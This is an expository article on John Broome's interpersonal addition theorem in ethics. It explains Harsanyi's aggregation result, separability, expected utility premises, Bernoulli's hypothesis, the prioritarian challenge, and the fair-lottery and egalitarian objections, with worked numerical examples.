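# Broome's interpersonal addition theorem: from separability and expected utility to adding up wellbeing

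## Personal good, overall good and the theorem's premises

The interpersonal addition theorem is a result in the theory of value, the part of ethics that asks what makes one state of affairs better than another. It relates how well things go for each person to how good things are overall. John Broome, then in the economics department at Bristol University, set it out in *Weighing goods* (1991), reworking a proof that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Roughly, the theorem says that overall good is a sum, with one term for each person, if two conditions hold. The first is that rankings of uncertain alternatives by goodness, both for each person and overall, follow the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. The second is that whatever is better for someone and worse for no one is better overall.

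Utilitarians had asserted such a sum for two centuries. In *Modern utilitarianism*, Broome divides the traditional doctrine into four principles. Consequentialism is the principle that one should do the act with the best consequences. Personal good is the principle that the goodness of a state of affairs is its goodness for people. Additivity, which the theorem bears on, is the principle that this goodness is the total of individual wellbeing. Hedonism is the principle that wellbeing is the preponderance of pleasure over pain. Someone can accept one of these principles and doubt the rest.

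Utilitarians traditionally gave little argument for additivity. Jeremy Bentham said to "Sum up the numbers expressive of the degrees of good tendency" for each person whom an act affects, and then to take the balance. John Stuart Mill argued little more than that, since everyone's own happiness is good for them, the general happiness must be good for "the aggregate of all persons". Neither of them justified summing in particular, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, find that the later utilitarians Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare also took the sum for granted.

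Adding up wellbeing needs an argument because, under other formulas too, an outcome is better whenever one person gains and nobody loses. Suppose two people could have wellbeing of 4 each, or 7 and 2. The unequal pair is better if we add, by 9 to 8, but the equal pair is better if we multiply, by 16 to 14.

### Betterness, prospects and utility

Personal good, or wellbeing, is how well things go for one person. Overall good, which Broome also calls general good, is how good things are counting everyone. Broome starts with comparisons rather than numbers: for each person, a ranking of alternatives from better to worse for her, and one more ranking from better to worse overall. Each ranking is a betterness relation, and the theorem is about how the overall ranking depends on the personal ones. The population is fixed; Broome took up changing populations in a later book, *Weighing Lives*.

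The alternatives involve uncertainty. A state of nature is one of the ways the world might turn out, with a probability that the chooser does not control. A prospect is an uncertain alternative that gives an outcome for each state of nature. Here is a version of an example from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in which someone wonders whether to take an umbrella to work:

| Prospect | If it rains | If it stays dry |
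|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, but carrying an umbrella | dry, but carrying an umbrella |
| Leave it at home | soaked | dry, with both hands free |

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to rank such prospects. Its claim is that one can assign a number, a utility, to every outcome so that the better prospect always has the higher probability-weighted average. For a prospect A with outcomes A₁, A₂ and so on in states with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on:

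U(A) = p₁U(A₁) + p₂U(A₂) + …

The utilities come from comparisons between gambles. We can set the utility of "soaked" at 0 and of "dry, with both hands free" at 1. If being dry with an umbrella for certain is exactly as good for this person as an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst, its utility is 0.8. When the chance of rain is 50%, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.5, so taking it is better for her. When the chance is 10%, leaving it has an expected utility of 0.9 and is better.

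A ranking must satisfy four axioms to be represented in this way. *Completeness* means that of any two prospects, one is at least as good as the other. *Transitivity* means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. *Independence* means that mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two others doesn't change their order. *Continuity* means that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse. Broome calls a ranking that satisfies these axioms coherent.

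The end points 0 and 1 were arbitrary. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, gives another scale that works equally well, much like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

Many authors use "utility" as another word for wellbeing. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome complains that this usage leads to mistakes, and his theorem requires distinguishing the two. He uses "utility" to mean a number that represents a betterness relation. The 0.8 above identifies the gamble that is exactly as good for the person as being dry with an umbrella. It does not establish whether her wellbeing in that state is four fifths of the way from its level when she is soaked to its level when she is comfortable.

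### Separability

In *Weighing goods*, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre, goods have a location in each of three dimensions: time, people and states of nature. A ranking is separable if, whenever alternatives differ only in some locations, their order does not depend on what is in the other locations.

Suppose one option gives three people wellbeing levels of (4, 4, 3) and another gives them (7, 2, 3). The third person is equally well off in both, so if the ranking is separable across people, that person's level doesn't affect which option is better. If (4, 4, 3) is better than (7, 2, 3), then (4, 4, 9) must be better than (7, 2, 9).

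Some natural rankings fail this test, such as one that scores each distribution by its total wellbeing minus two fifths of the gap between the best-off and worst-off person.

| Distribution | Total | Gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 3) | 11 | 1 | 10.6 |
| (7, 2, 3) | 12 | 5 | 10.0 |
| (4, 4, 9) | 17 | 5 | 15.0 |
| (7, 2, 9) | 18 | 7 | 15.2 |

The equal pair ranks higher when the third person is at 3, but the unequal pair ranks higher when the third person is at 9, because the gap is then large whatever happens to the other two. Yet under this formula an improvement for one person alone always raises the score. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls a ranking weakly separable if the order of lists that differ in a *single* place never depends on the other places, and strongly separable if the same holds for lists that differ in several places. The gap formula is weakly but not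 strongly separable.

Separability across states of nature is part of expected utility theory. If two prospects have the same outcome in some state, that state contributes the same term to both averages, and the term drops out of the comparison. Separability across people follows from Broome's premises but is not one of them.

### From Fleming and Harsanyi to Broome

The economist Marcus Fleming (1952), in *A Cardinal Concept of Welfare*, started from separability across people and did not use probability. One reason he gave for assuming separability was that we can hardly judge what to do if the answer depends on how things are for people we cannot affect and know little about, such as far-future inhabitants of the Earth or Martians. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk present the proof, it uses a small improvement for one person as a unit to mark out steps of equal moral value on everyone else's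 scale. Separability ensures that a step has the same value whatever the people it doesn't affect have, so one can compare distributions by counting steps. The method needs at least three people.

Gérard Debreu proved a general result of this kind in 1960. Given a technical continuity condition, a complete and transitive ranking of lists with three or more entries comes from adding up a number for each entry exactly when the ranking is strongly separable. But the numbers need not be wellbeing. For example, if everyone's wellbeing is positive, ranking distributions by the product of people's wellbeing is the same as ranking them by the sum of its logarithms, so this ranking is also strongly separable.

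Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, endorsed Fleming's argument and added a theorem that brings in uncertainty. The theorem is stated, as is usual in economics, in terms of preferences. It assumes that each person's preferences among prospects obey expected utility theory, that there are "social" preferences which also obey it, and that the social preferences satisfy the Pareto principle. Under this principle, one prospect is socially preferred to another if someone prefers it and no one prefers the other, and the two are socially indifferent if everyone is indifferent between them. It follows, as Broome (1990) summarises the result in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, that social utility can be taken to be the sum of individual utilities. Broome adds that Harsanyi's original purpose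 was to link attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality.

Broome keeps the mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem but replaces each person's preferences with her betterness relation, and social preferences with overall betterness. *Utilitarianism and expected utility* (Broome 1987) presents Harsanyi's result as a theorem of economics that, "suitably reinterpreted", is about the good of individuals and general good. The 1991 book develops this reading in full.

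One reason to state the theorem in terms of good rather than preferences is that people's preferences can be a poor guide to what is good for them, since they may form them hastily, imprudently or on bad information. A patient who misreads a label, for example, may prefer the bottle that will make her ill. Most philosophers who tie wellbeing to preference therefore appeal to what the person would prefer if she were rational and well informed. But this is one theory of wellbeing among several, and Harsanyi's conclusion does not depend on it, as Broome argues in *General and Personal Good*.

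Broome expected economists to suspect that speaking of a person's good, rather than their preferences, is paternalistic. In the preface to *Weighing goods* he replies that it is not in itself paternalistic, and that his version is more general because it also covers cases where preferences do not determine a person's good. Greaves also switches from preferences to good, for the simpler reason that anyone who wants to defend utilitarianism needs a conclusion about which things are better. A reader who thinks that wellbeing is the satisfaction of preferences can restate that conclusion in terms of preferences.

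Broome also thinks the Pareto principle is false as economists state it. He calls it an "ill-begotten hybrid" because it joins individual *preferences* to general *good*. In his view, a principle may link people's preferences to what should come about, as a democratic principle does, or link people's good to general good. For example, a majority's wish for a new stadium may be a reason to build it even if the stadium will do nobody any good, but it does not follow that building it would be better.

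### The premises

Broome's theorem has five premises, if one counts the assumptions that many statements of it leave in the background.

1. Each person's betterness relation obeys expected utility theory. This is a claim about what is better for her, and it could be true of someone whose actual preferences are a mess. Broome (1991), in *The Coherence of Good*, a chapter of the book, explores the obvious way to defend it, which is to show that rational preferences are coherent and then to identify each betterness relation with some rational preference relation. He concludes that this route cannot be completely successful, and so the coherence of good needs some defence of its own.

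2. The overall betterness relation obeys expected utility theory as well. This is a separate assumption, since a set of coherent rankings, one per person, does not guarantee a coherent overall ranking. Majority voting is the familiar warning: three people with perfectly transitive rankings can produce majorities for A over B, B over C, and C over A.

3. All these relations use the same probabilities. If rain has a probability of one half in working out what is better for Ann, it has a probability of one half in working out what is better for Bob and what is better overall. Harsanyi's own proof took probabilities to be objective and known to everyone. Later proofs let them vary from person to person at the start, but Broome shows that this freedom disappears: those proofs go by way of a result that the individual and overall probabilities must agree if the other premises hold.

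4. The principle of personal good holds. If two prospects are equally good for everyone, they are equally good; if one is better for someone and worse for no one, it is better.

5. Any combination of personal outcomes, across people and states, is available for comparison. Broome calls this the rectangular field assumption.

Broome replaces the Pareto principle with the principle of personal good, which applies to prospects as well as final outcomes. Suppose a new vaccine improves Ann's prospects and leaves everyone else's as good as before. Then the prospect with the vaccine is better overall, even though Ann may be one of the few people it harms. On its own, the principle doesn't determine whether a change is better overall when it is better for Ann and worse for Bob, and nearly every practical question involves such a tradeoff.

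The principle also implies that nothing can make one prospect better than another unless it makes a difference to how good they are for somebody. This excludes what Harsanyi called "the separate interests of a superindividual state or of impersonal cultural values", as he intended. For example, if a great painting burns in a locked vault, that makes the world worse only if the loss is bad for someone.

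The rectangular field assumption requires the rankings to cover every combination of the outcomes each person might have in each state of nature. Suppose there are two people and two states, and each person might have any of three outcomes in each state. That makes four person-state pairs with three possible outcomes each, so the rankings must cover all 81 prospects. Some of these may be bizarre, such as a drought for Ann in the same week as steady rain for her next-door neighbour. With only two pairs, one could plot the outcomes for each along an axis, and the available combinations would fill a rectangle.

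Harsanyi relied on an assumption of this kind without stating it. The philosopher Michael Resnik noticed the omission in 1983, and Harsanyi made the assumption explicit in 1992. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider it harmless, because ethical theory can compare situations that are merely logically possible. They add that Harsanyi's original version holds without it, though the algebra in the proof is then less intuitive and the proof no longer determines a unique set of weights.

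### The conclusion

Number the people from 1 to n, and let uᵢ(X) be the expected utility of a prospect X on a scale that represents person i's betterness relation. Given the five premises, there are positive numbers a₁ to aₙ such that the following formula represents overall betterness:

V(X) = a₁u₁(X) + a₂u₂(X) + … + aₙuₙ(X), or V = Σ aᵢuᵢ for short.

One prospect is at least as good overall as another exactly when its V is at least as great. The weights are positive because of the second half of the principle of personal good, which concerns prospects that are better for someone and worse for no one. Harsanyi's 1955 proof used only the half about equally good prospects, which by itself allows a weight to be zero or negative. If a person's weight were negative, a gain to that person would make things worse overall.

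The weights do not, on their own, measure how much each person matters, because they depend on the units of the utility scales, which are arbitrary. Suppose Ann's weight is 1 and Bob's is 2, and each has a scale running from 0 to 1. One prospect gives Ann a utility of 0.6 and Bob 0.3, and a second gives Ann 0.2 and Bob 0.6. The weighted totals are 1.2 and 1.4, so the second prospect is better. If we stretch Bob's scale to run from 0 to 2, his utilities double, his weight falls to 1, and the totals stay the same. The weights can always be absorbed into the scales in this way, and many authors write the conclusion as an unweighted sum.

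Equal weights are meaningful only if everyone's utility is on a common scale, which requires a further premise, impartiality. This is the principle that an outcome gets neither better nor worse if people swap levels of wellbeing. It presupposes that one can compare levels of wellbeing between people, so that it makes sense to say that Ann in one outcome is exactly as well off as Bob in another. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that, given impartiality and the other premises, the same function can convert everyone's wellbeing into utility, and overall good is the unweighted sum of those utilities. Overall good is a sum of wellbeing only if that function is a straight line, which depends on a hypothesis about risk that Broome named after Daniel Bernoulli.

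## How the premises yield a sum, and whether it is a sum of wellbeing

We can write a prospect as a grid, with a row for each state of nature and a column for each person. Each cell gives that person's wellbeing in that state. The two prospects below depend on the toss of a fair coin.

| | Ann | Bob | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prospect, heads | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| First prospect, tails | 7 | 2 | 9 |
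| Second prospect, heads | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Second prospect, tails | 4 | 4 | 9 |

Under either prospect, Ann has an even chance of 4 or 7, Bob has an even chance of 4 or 2, and Cat has an even chance of 3 or 9. So the prospects are equally good for everyone and, by the principle of personal good, equally good overall. Overall betterness also obeys expected utility theory, so the overall utility of each prospect is the average of its two rows. The averages must be equal, which means that

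V(4, 4, 3) + V(7, 2, 9) = V(7, 2, 3) + V(4, 4, 9)

and therefore

V(4, 4, 3) − V(7, 2, 3) = V(4, 4, 9) − V(7, 2, 9).

The left side compares two ways for Ann and Bob to fare when Cat is at 3, and the right side compares them when Cat is at 9. The two differences are equal, so Cat's level doesn't affect which way is better, which is what separability across people means. Fleming had to assume separability, but here it follows from the other premises, a discovery Broome credits to Harsanyi.

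A formula that violates separability therefore conflicts with the premises. For example, the formula that penalises the gap between the best-off and worst-off person ranks (4, 4, 3) above (7, 2, 3), and (7, 2, 9) above (4, 4, 9). So the first prospect has the better outcome however the coin lands, even though the two prospects are equally good for each person.

The general proof works on the same grid. Expected utility theory makes each row separable, and the principle of personal good makes each column separable. If two prospects differ only in Ann's column, the one that is better for Ann is better overall, whatever is in the other columns. Each row overlaps each column in one cell. The economist W. M. Gorman proved in 1968 that when two overlapping groups of places are separable, then, under mild conditions, so are the places they share, the places that belong to only one of them, and the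 two groups taken together. Applying this result repeatedly shows that every group of cells is separable, and Debreu's theorem then gives a sum over cells. Two people and two states make four cells, which is why the theorem holds for two people while Fleming's method needs three.

### The sum in a two-person case

Broome says that the additive structure "arises from the mathematics, in a not very intuitive fashion". Gustafsson and Kowalczyk quote this and offer a proof of the two-person case that makes it easier to see where the addition comes from.

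Ann and Bob will each get a piece of fruit. For both of them a banana is best, with a utility of 1, and a coconut is worst, with a utility of 0. Suppose an apple has a utility of 0.6 for Ann, so that it is just as good for her as a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut. A strawberry has a utility of 0.4 for Bob. Overall utility is 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts. Suppose it is 0.5 if one gets a banana and the other a coconut, whoever gets the banana. We want to find x, the overall utility of an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob.

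Consider two ways of using a coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Ann: apple; Bob: strawberry | Ann: coconut; Bob: coconut |
| Separately | Ann: apple; Bob: coconut | Ann: coconut; Bob: strawberry |

Under either prospect, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. The two prospects are equally good for each person, so they are equally good overall. The first prospect has an expected overall utility of 0.5x.

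The value of the second is the average of the utilities of its two outcomes. In one, Ann has an apple and Bob has a coconut. Replacing the apple with a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut would be just as good for Ann and wouldn't affect Bob, so this outcome has an overall utility of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. By the same reasoning, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob has an overall utility of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The average is 0.25, so 0.5x = 0.25 and x = 0.5, which is the weighted sum of Ann's 0.6 and Bob's 0.4.

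The crucial step is to treat the two uses of the coin as equally good. Anyone who cares whether people are lucky together or one is lucky only when another is unlucky will object to this step.

### Weaker premises

Some of the premises can be relaxed. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, keep transitivity and a strong form of independence but drop continuity and completeness. Their example is a person who finds fame and love only roughly comparable, and who values either one infinitely more than money. Representing such a ranking takes a list of numbers rather than a single number. If the population is finite and the Pareto conditions hold, including one for options that are incomparable for somebody, the overall ranking can still be represented by a sum of these more complex individual values. With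 infinitely many people, it can be represented by a linear function of the individual values, though that function may not be a sum.

The Pareto condition can also fail slightly without much effect. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, considers a decision maker who may rank one option below another even when everyone considers the first at least as good, as long as the gap is never more than ε on the decision maker's own utility scale. Some weighted sum of individual utilities is then within ε/2 of the decision maker's utility for every option. For example, if the scale runs from 0 to 100 and the violations never exceed 2 points, some weighted sum is accurate to within 1 point.

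### Risk and inequality

None of this shows that the sum is a sum of wellbeing. Suppose that everyone's utility is the square root of their wellbeing, and that two people could have a wellbeing of 5 each, or one could have 10 and the other 0. Total wellbeing is the same either way, but the utilities add up to about 4.47 in the equal case and 3.16 in the unequal one, so the equal distribution is better. Now suppose that one person can have either 5 for certain or an even chance of 10 or 0. The certain 5 is better for her, because it has a utility of about 2.24 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 1.58.

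These are the same calculations, except that the second divides by two. For one person, a certain 2.5 is exactly as good as an even chance of 10 or 0, so it would be worth giving up as much as 2.5 of the expected 5 to avoid the gamble. For two people, (2.5, 2.5) is exactly as good as (10, 0). A different curve would change both 2.5 figures by the same amount. So, given the premises and impartiality, inequality in wellbeing is bad to exactly the extent that risk to wellbeing is bad. Broome finds this surprising, because weighing one person's interests against another's raises questions of fairness that a risk to a single person does not.

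If utility rises more and more slowly as wellbeing rises, as the square root does, the theorem supports prioritarianism, the view that a gain in wellbeing counts for more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms. If utility rises in a straight line with wellbeing, the theorem supports utilitarianism. Harsanyi intended to argue for utilitarianism, but Broome considers the theorem by far the strongest argument for prioritarianism, at least for people who already think equality is valuable.

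### Bernoulli's hypothesis

The graph is a straight line if Bernoulli's hypothesis is true. According to this hypothesis, one prospect is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected wellbeing is at least as great. Wellbeing would then be one of the person's utility scales, and these scales differ only in unit and zero point.

Daniel Bernoulli seems to have assumed this in 1738, when he showed that $100 for certain can be better than an even chance of $200 or nothing. He explained this by saying that extra money brings less and less benefit. As Broome notes, Bernoulli could easily have added that a given *benefit* for certain can be better than an even chance of double that benefit or nothing, but he did not. The hypothesis rules that out, which makes it hard to believe at first. For example, if a person's day is as good as the number of hours she spends thinking about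 philosophy, the hypothesis implies that one hour for certain is no better than an even chance of two hours or none.

Expected utility theory does not determine which scale measures wellbeing, because people's choices are consistent with more than one. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1951 that one could square the usual utility numbers and describe people as maximising the expected square root of the new numbers, without any change in their choices.

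Amartya Sen raised this objection against Harsanyi in the 1970s, and John Weymark developed it in 1991. They accepted that overall good might be a sum of utilities, but denied that this was utilitarianism, because Harsanyi had not connected those utilities to wellbeing. In Greaves's more exact version, nothing guarantees that if one improvement in a person's life adds twice as much utility as another, it also adds twice as much wellbeing. Harsanyi replied that utility expresses the "subjective importance" of things to people, and accused Sen of a "camouflage operation" to avoid admitting to being a utilitarian. Broome thinks Harsanyi's defence rests on mistaking a technical term for an ordinary English word. Sen is right that the theorem needs supplementing.

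Broome tries to supply what is missing by asking what makes one amount of wellbeing larger than another. He suggests that the larger amount is the one that counts for more when we weigh the two against each other. Suppose a middling outcome for certain is better for someone than an even chance of a good or a bad one. The gamble offers a possible gain and a possible loss, and the loss evidently counts for more. If so, we might say that the loss of wellbeing is larger than the gain, which is also what the utilities imply:

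u(middling) − u(bad) > u(good) − u(middling)

Broome admits that this is weak by itself. The gain and the loss might be the same size, and the gamble might be worse because risk is bad. But by Harsanyi's theorem, the same utilities also determine how one person's gain weighs against another person's loss. Broome thinks this double role makes it much more plausible that they measure wellbeing. *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good* (Broome 1992) extends the reasoning to weighing different times against each other.

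A prioritarian can resist this, because the premises make the two kinds of weighing match whatever the shape of the graph. The match makes it simpler to identify utility with wellbeing, but it would also hold if wellbeing were the square of utility. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest another reason to favour the straight line. Given impartiality, the correct attitude to risk in wellbeing must be the same for everyone, and neutrality stands out as the symmetrical choice, whereas any particular degree of caution looks arbitrary. This is suggestive, but the correct degree of caution might be a fact that is hard to discover.

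### Whether wellbeing had a scale to begin with

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) respond to Sen and Weymark with a further theorem. They imagine an observer who ranks outcomes by the classical utilitarian sum, and assume that this ranking extends to lotteries and satisfies expected utility theory and the Pareto principle there. They prove that the quantities in the classical sum must then be expected-utility representations of each individual's preferences. This is roughly because the observer's ranking of outcomes has two additive representations, the classical sum and Harsanyi's, and when the outcomes are varied enough, these can differ only in their units and zero points. But a critic can question whether such an observer is possible, because if risk to wellbeing is bad for people, someone who ranks outcomes by total wellbeing can't satisfy the premises for lotteries.

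Greaves thinks this kind of response concedes too much, because it assumes that "wellbeing" already refers to a definite quantity. In her view, the word probably had no determinate scale before decision theory. People could say which of two lives was better and roughly compare some gains and losses, but their usage did not determine one exact measure.

She compares this to moving cubic boxes through doorways of various widths. Everyone can tell which of two boxes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side length, twice the face area or twice the volume. Ordinary usage doesn't settle which, so anyone who needs an exact answer has to choose. Similarly, Harsanyi could stipulate that differences in wellbeing match differences in utility. This would make an unclear concept of wellbeing precise without replacing it with a different concept. The theorem would then show that the precise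 version of utilitarianism is true, provided that the premises and impartiality hold.

The reply depends on there being no other scale that "wellbeing" already meant. Greaves considers some candidates:

- If wellbeing is pleasure, one could count the distinguishable steps between two levels of pleasure. But there might be many steps between two states high on the scale and few between two lower states, even if the two differences seem equally important.
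- One could measure whatever in the brain turns out to underlie pleasure, such as a rate of neural firing. This has a similar problem, since a physical quantity need not track how much a change matters.
- One could treat wellbeing as a sum of components such as health and education. That works only if the value of each component is independent of the others, which is doubtful.

The utility scale does better in this respect because it comes from judgements about which risks are worth taking, and so from judgements of importance. Greaves tentatively concludes that "wellbeing" either meant something that matches utility or was indeterminate. If it had determinately meant something else, Harsanyi's premises would have implied that utilitarianism is false.

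Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe a rival that is harder to dismiss. If we can directly judge whether moving from one outcome to another is a greater improvement than moving from a third to a fourth, and our judgements are consistent enough, they yield a scale without any reference to risk. Sen held something like this view, since he thought he could tell the sizes of gains and losses by introspection. Bernoulli's hypothesis is a substantive claim that could be false if such judgements have a content of their own, but it is a reasonable way to define a scale if they are too vague to support one.

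### The challenge to prioritarians

Prioritarians need a scale of wellbeing that is independent of wellbeing's contribution to overall good. Otherwise their view is hard to distinguish from utilitarianism. Suppose a prioritarian says that overall good is the sum of the square roots of people's wellbeing, so that (4, 4) is as good as (16, 0). A utilitarian could relabel the levels 0, 4 and 16 as 0, 2 and 4, and say that the two distributions are equally good because 2 + 2 = 4 + 0. The two would rank every outcome and every gamble the same way, and disagree only about which numbers to assign to levels of wellbeing.

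Utility is the obvious scale for wellbeing, and if we use it, the theorem makes overall good the sum of people's wellbeing. Prioritarians who accept the premises therefore need a different measure, and in *Equality versus Priority*, Broome (2015) doubts that their view is intelligible. In *The Priority View*, McCarthy avoids this difficulty by defining prioritarianism without measurements of wellbeing, but he also argues that the view fails on ethical and conceptual grounds.

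In *Prioritarianism and Uncertainty* (2001), the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz argues that prioritarians should instead keep the principle of personal good for outcomes but reject it for prospects. On this interpretation, the extra weight for the worse off enters into moral evaluation but not into what is good for a person. Prioritarians can then accept Bernoulli's hypothesis, as *Prioritarianism for Prospects* (2002) recommends, and use utility to measure wellbeing. The theorem does not apply to this view because the view rejects one of its premises.

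A drawback of Rabinowicz's theory is that a prospect can be better overall even though it is worse for everyone. Suppose two people can either have a wellbeing of 4 each for certain, or take a gamble together in which both get 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Under Bernoulli's hypothesis, the gamble is better for each of them, with an expected wellbeing of 5. But if moral value is the sum of the square roots of wellbeing, the certain outcome has a value of 4 and the gamble has an expected value of only 3.16. The certain outcome would also be better overall if only one person were affected, so a benefactor with nobody else to consider would sometimes have to choose what was worse for that person. Broome accepts that the theory is coherent, but its appeal depends on whether morality can require such a choice.

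### Weights and comparisons between people

In the fruit example, the weights were 0.5 each because a banana for one person and a coconut for the other had an overall utility of 0.5. Suppose instead that giving Ann the banana and Bob the coconut is as good overall as a 70% chance of two bananas and a 30% chance of two coconuts. Ann's weight is then 0.7 and Bob's is 0.3, and the apple and strawberry together have an overall utility of 0.54. This change doesn't affect what is good for Ann or what is good for Bob. The weights come from the overall ranking and the choice of scales.

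Broome argued in 1987 that the theorem presupposes that we can compare Ann's good with Bob's. The premise that the overall ranking is complete gives this some support, since such a ranking must settle every conflict between Ann and Bob. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had argued in 1971 that we can instead derive the comparisons from each person's preferences and a social ranking that we judge to be fair. Nebel (2022), in *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, rejects both positions and sides with Harsanyi, who held that the theorem supports a broadly utilitarian view even if no such comparisons exist. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree, because the numbers in their proof are positions on the overall scale. Ann's contribution of 0.3 and Bob's of 0.2 measure how good outcomes are overall, so we can add them without asking whether Ann is better off than Bob.

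In *Weighing goods*, Broome goes further and holds that ethical judgements help to fix how much good a benefit does. Saying that a benefit to Ann counts for more than one to Bob means that it would be better to bring about Ann's. The meaning of quantities of good ensures that their total equals overall good. On this view the sum is partly a matter of definition, so the substantive ethical claims are in the premises. Nebel disagrees and is inclined to think that people's wellbeing can be compared in some independent way.

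Utilitarianism does require comparisons between people, and it also requires equal weights. Even if everyone's utility matches their wellbeing, the five premises allow a formula that counts Ann's wellbeing twice and Bob's once, as Greaves acknowledges. Impartiality excludes this formula, because impartiality requires an outcome to be equally good if Ann and Bob swap levels of wellbeing. With Ann at 5 and Bob at 3, the formula gives 13, but it gives 11 if they swap.

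Even then, the result may not be a sum of wellbeing in the strictest sense. Nebel points out in *The Sum of Well-Being* that utility scales have no natural zero. Similarly, if two rooms are each at 2 degrees Celsius, there is no sense in which their temperatures add up to 4 degrees. We can add *differences* in temperature, and likewise people's gains and losses. This is enough to rank outcomes for a fixed population, because moving the zero changes every total by the same amount. To compare populations of different sizes, we would also need to know which level of wellbeing counts as zero.

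## Fair lotteries and equality as objections

The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's theorem in 1967 with a case about sharing out chances. In one version of it, a hospital has one kidney, and Ann and Bob need it equally and have waited equally long. Whoever gets it will have a wellbeing of 1, and the other will have 0.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
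| Toss a coin for it | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

The outcomes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good, so they have the same overall utility, v. Giving the kidney to Ann has an expected utility of v, and so does tossing the coin, since 0.5v + 0.5v = v. Yet many people think tossing the coin would be better, because it gives Bob a chance.

This judgement violates the independence axiom, and therefore the premise that overall betterness obeys expected utility theory. The two prospects have the same outcome on heads and equally good outcomes on tails, so independence implies that they are equally good. The judgement doesn't violate the principle of personal good, because the coin toss is worse for Ann than a certain kidney but better for Bob than no chance of one, and the principle doesn't settle such conflicts.

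Someone who agrees with Diamond could therefore keep the principle of personal good and rank prospects by, say, the sum of the square roots of people's *expected* wellbeing. The coin toss then scores about 1.41 and giving the kidney to Ann scores 1. But once the coin has landed heads, Ann's expected wellbeing is 1 and Bob's is 0, so the same formula ranks another toss above giving Ann the kidney, and the problem repeats after every toss. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2010) mentions a reply by the economists Epstein and Segal, who let decisions depend on the past. On their view, expected wellbeing is calculated at a single relevant time, so one toss is enough.

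### Equality between people with the same prospects

Broome's own example concerns equality of outcomes. It has two prospects, G and H, which depend on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| G | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |
| H | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |

Under either prospect, each person has an even chance of 2 or 1, so the principle of personal good ranks G and H as equally good. An egalitarian thinks it is bad for some people to be worse off than others, and so will prefer G, because G guarantees equality and H guarantees inequality. If the egalitarian scores each outcome by total wellbeing minus half the gap between the two people, G has an average score of 3 and H has 2.5.

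This egalitarian obeys expected utility theory, because her preference for G comes from averaging the scores of outcomes. But she rejects the principle of personal good for prospects. A defence of the theorem against Diamond may therefore fail against the egalitarian, and vice versa.

The preference for G is also less secure than it first looks. Bovens (2014), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, considers three ways in which contaminated food might threaten three people, with three equally likely states:

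| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated risk | all three die | nobody dies | nobody dies |
| Anti-correlated risk | Ann dies | Bob dies | Cat dies |
| Focused risk | Ann dies | Ann dies | Ann dies |

A utilitarian is indifferent between the three risks. Someone who cares about equal chances, as Diamond did, thinks the focused risk is worst. Someone who cares about equal outcomes thinks the correlated risk is best, for the same reason that an egalitarian prefers G to H. But someone who most wants to avoid a catastrophe in which everybody dies thinks the correlated risk is worst. Bovens suspects that avoiding catastrophe may matter more if the bad outcome is death, and avoiding inequality if it is a ruinous medical bill.

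### Can a prioritarian prefer G?

Broome uses G and H to separate egalitarians from prioritarians. If a prioritarian adds up the square roots of people's wellbeing, G scores either 2.83 or 2, depending on the coin, for an average of about 2.41. H scores about 2.41 whichever way the coin lands. The two prospects also tie if the prioritarian uses any other function in place of the square root.

Fleurbaey (2015), in *Equality versus Priority: How Relevant Is the Distinction?*, replies that some egalitarians and prioritarians may share a ranking for different reasons. A prioritarian can transform the total value of each outcome before taking expectations. Suppose she adds up the square roots and then squares the sum. This doesn't change how she ranks outcomes, because a larger sum has a larger square, but it changes the averages. G now scores 8 or 4, with an average of 6, and H scores about 5.83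 either way, so G is better.

Expected utility theory permits this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out, even someone who ranks outcomes by total wellbeing could let utility be any increasing function of that total. The squared formula also does better than Rabinowicz's version of prioritarianism when the choice is between 4 each for certain and a joint gamble on 10 each or nothing. It favours the gamble, by 20 to 16, and the gamble gives each person higher expected wellbeing.

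Broome's answer rests on what makes a view prioritarian. He takes it to have an additively separable value function, with one term for each person, and squaring the sum destroys this:

(√a + √b)² = a + b + 2√(ab)

The last term depends on both people's levels at once. Someone who uses this formula is therefore not a prioritarian in Broome's sense, even though she ranks all certain outcomes as a prioritarian would.

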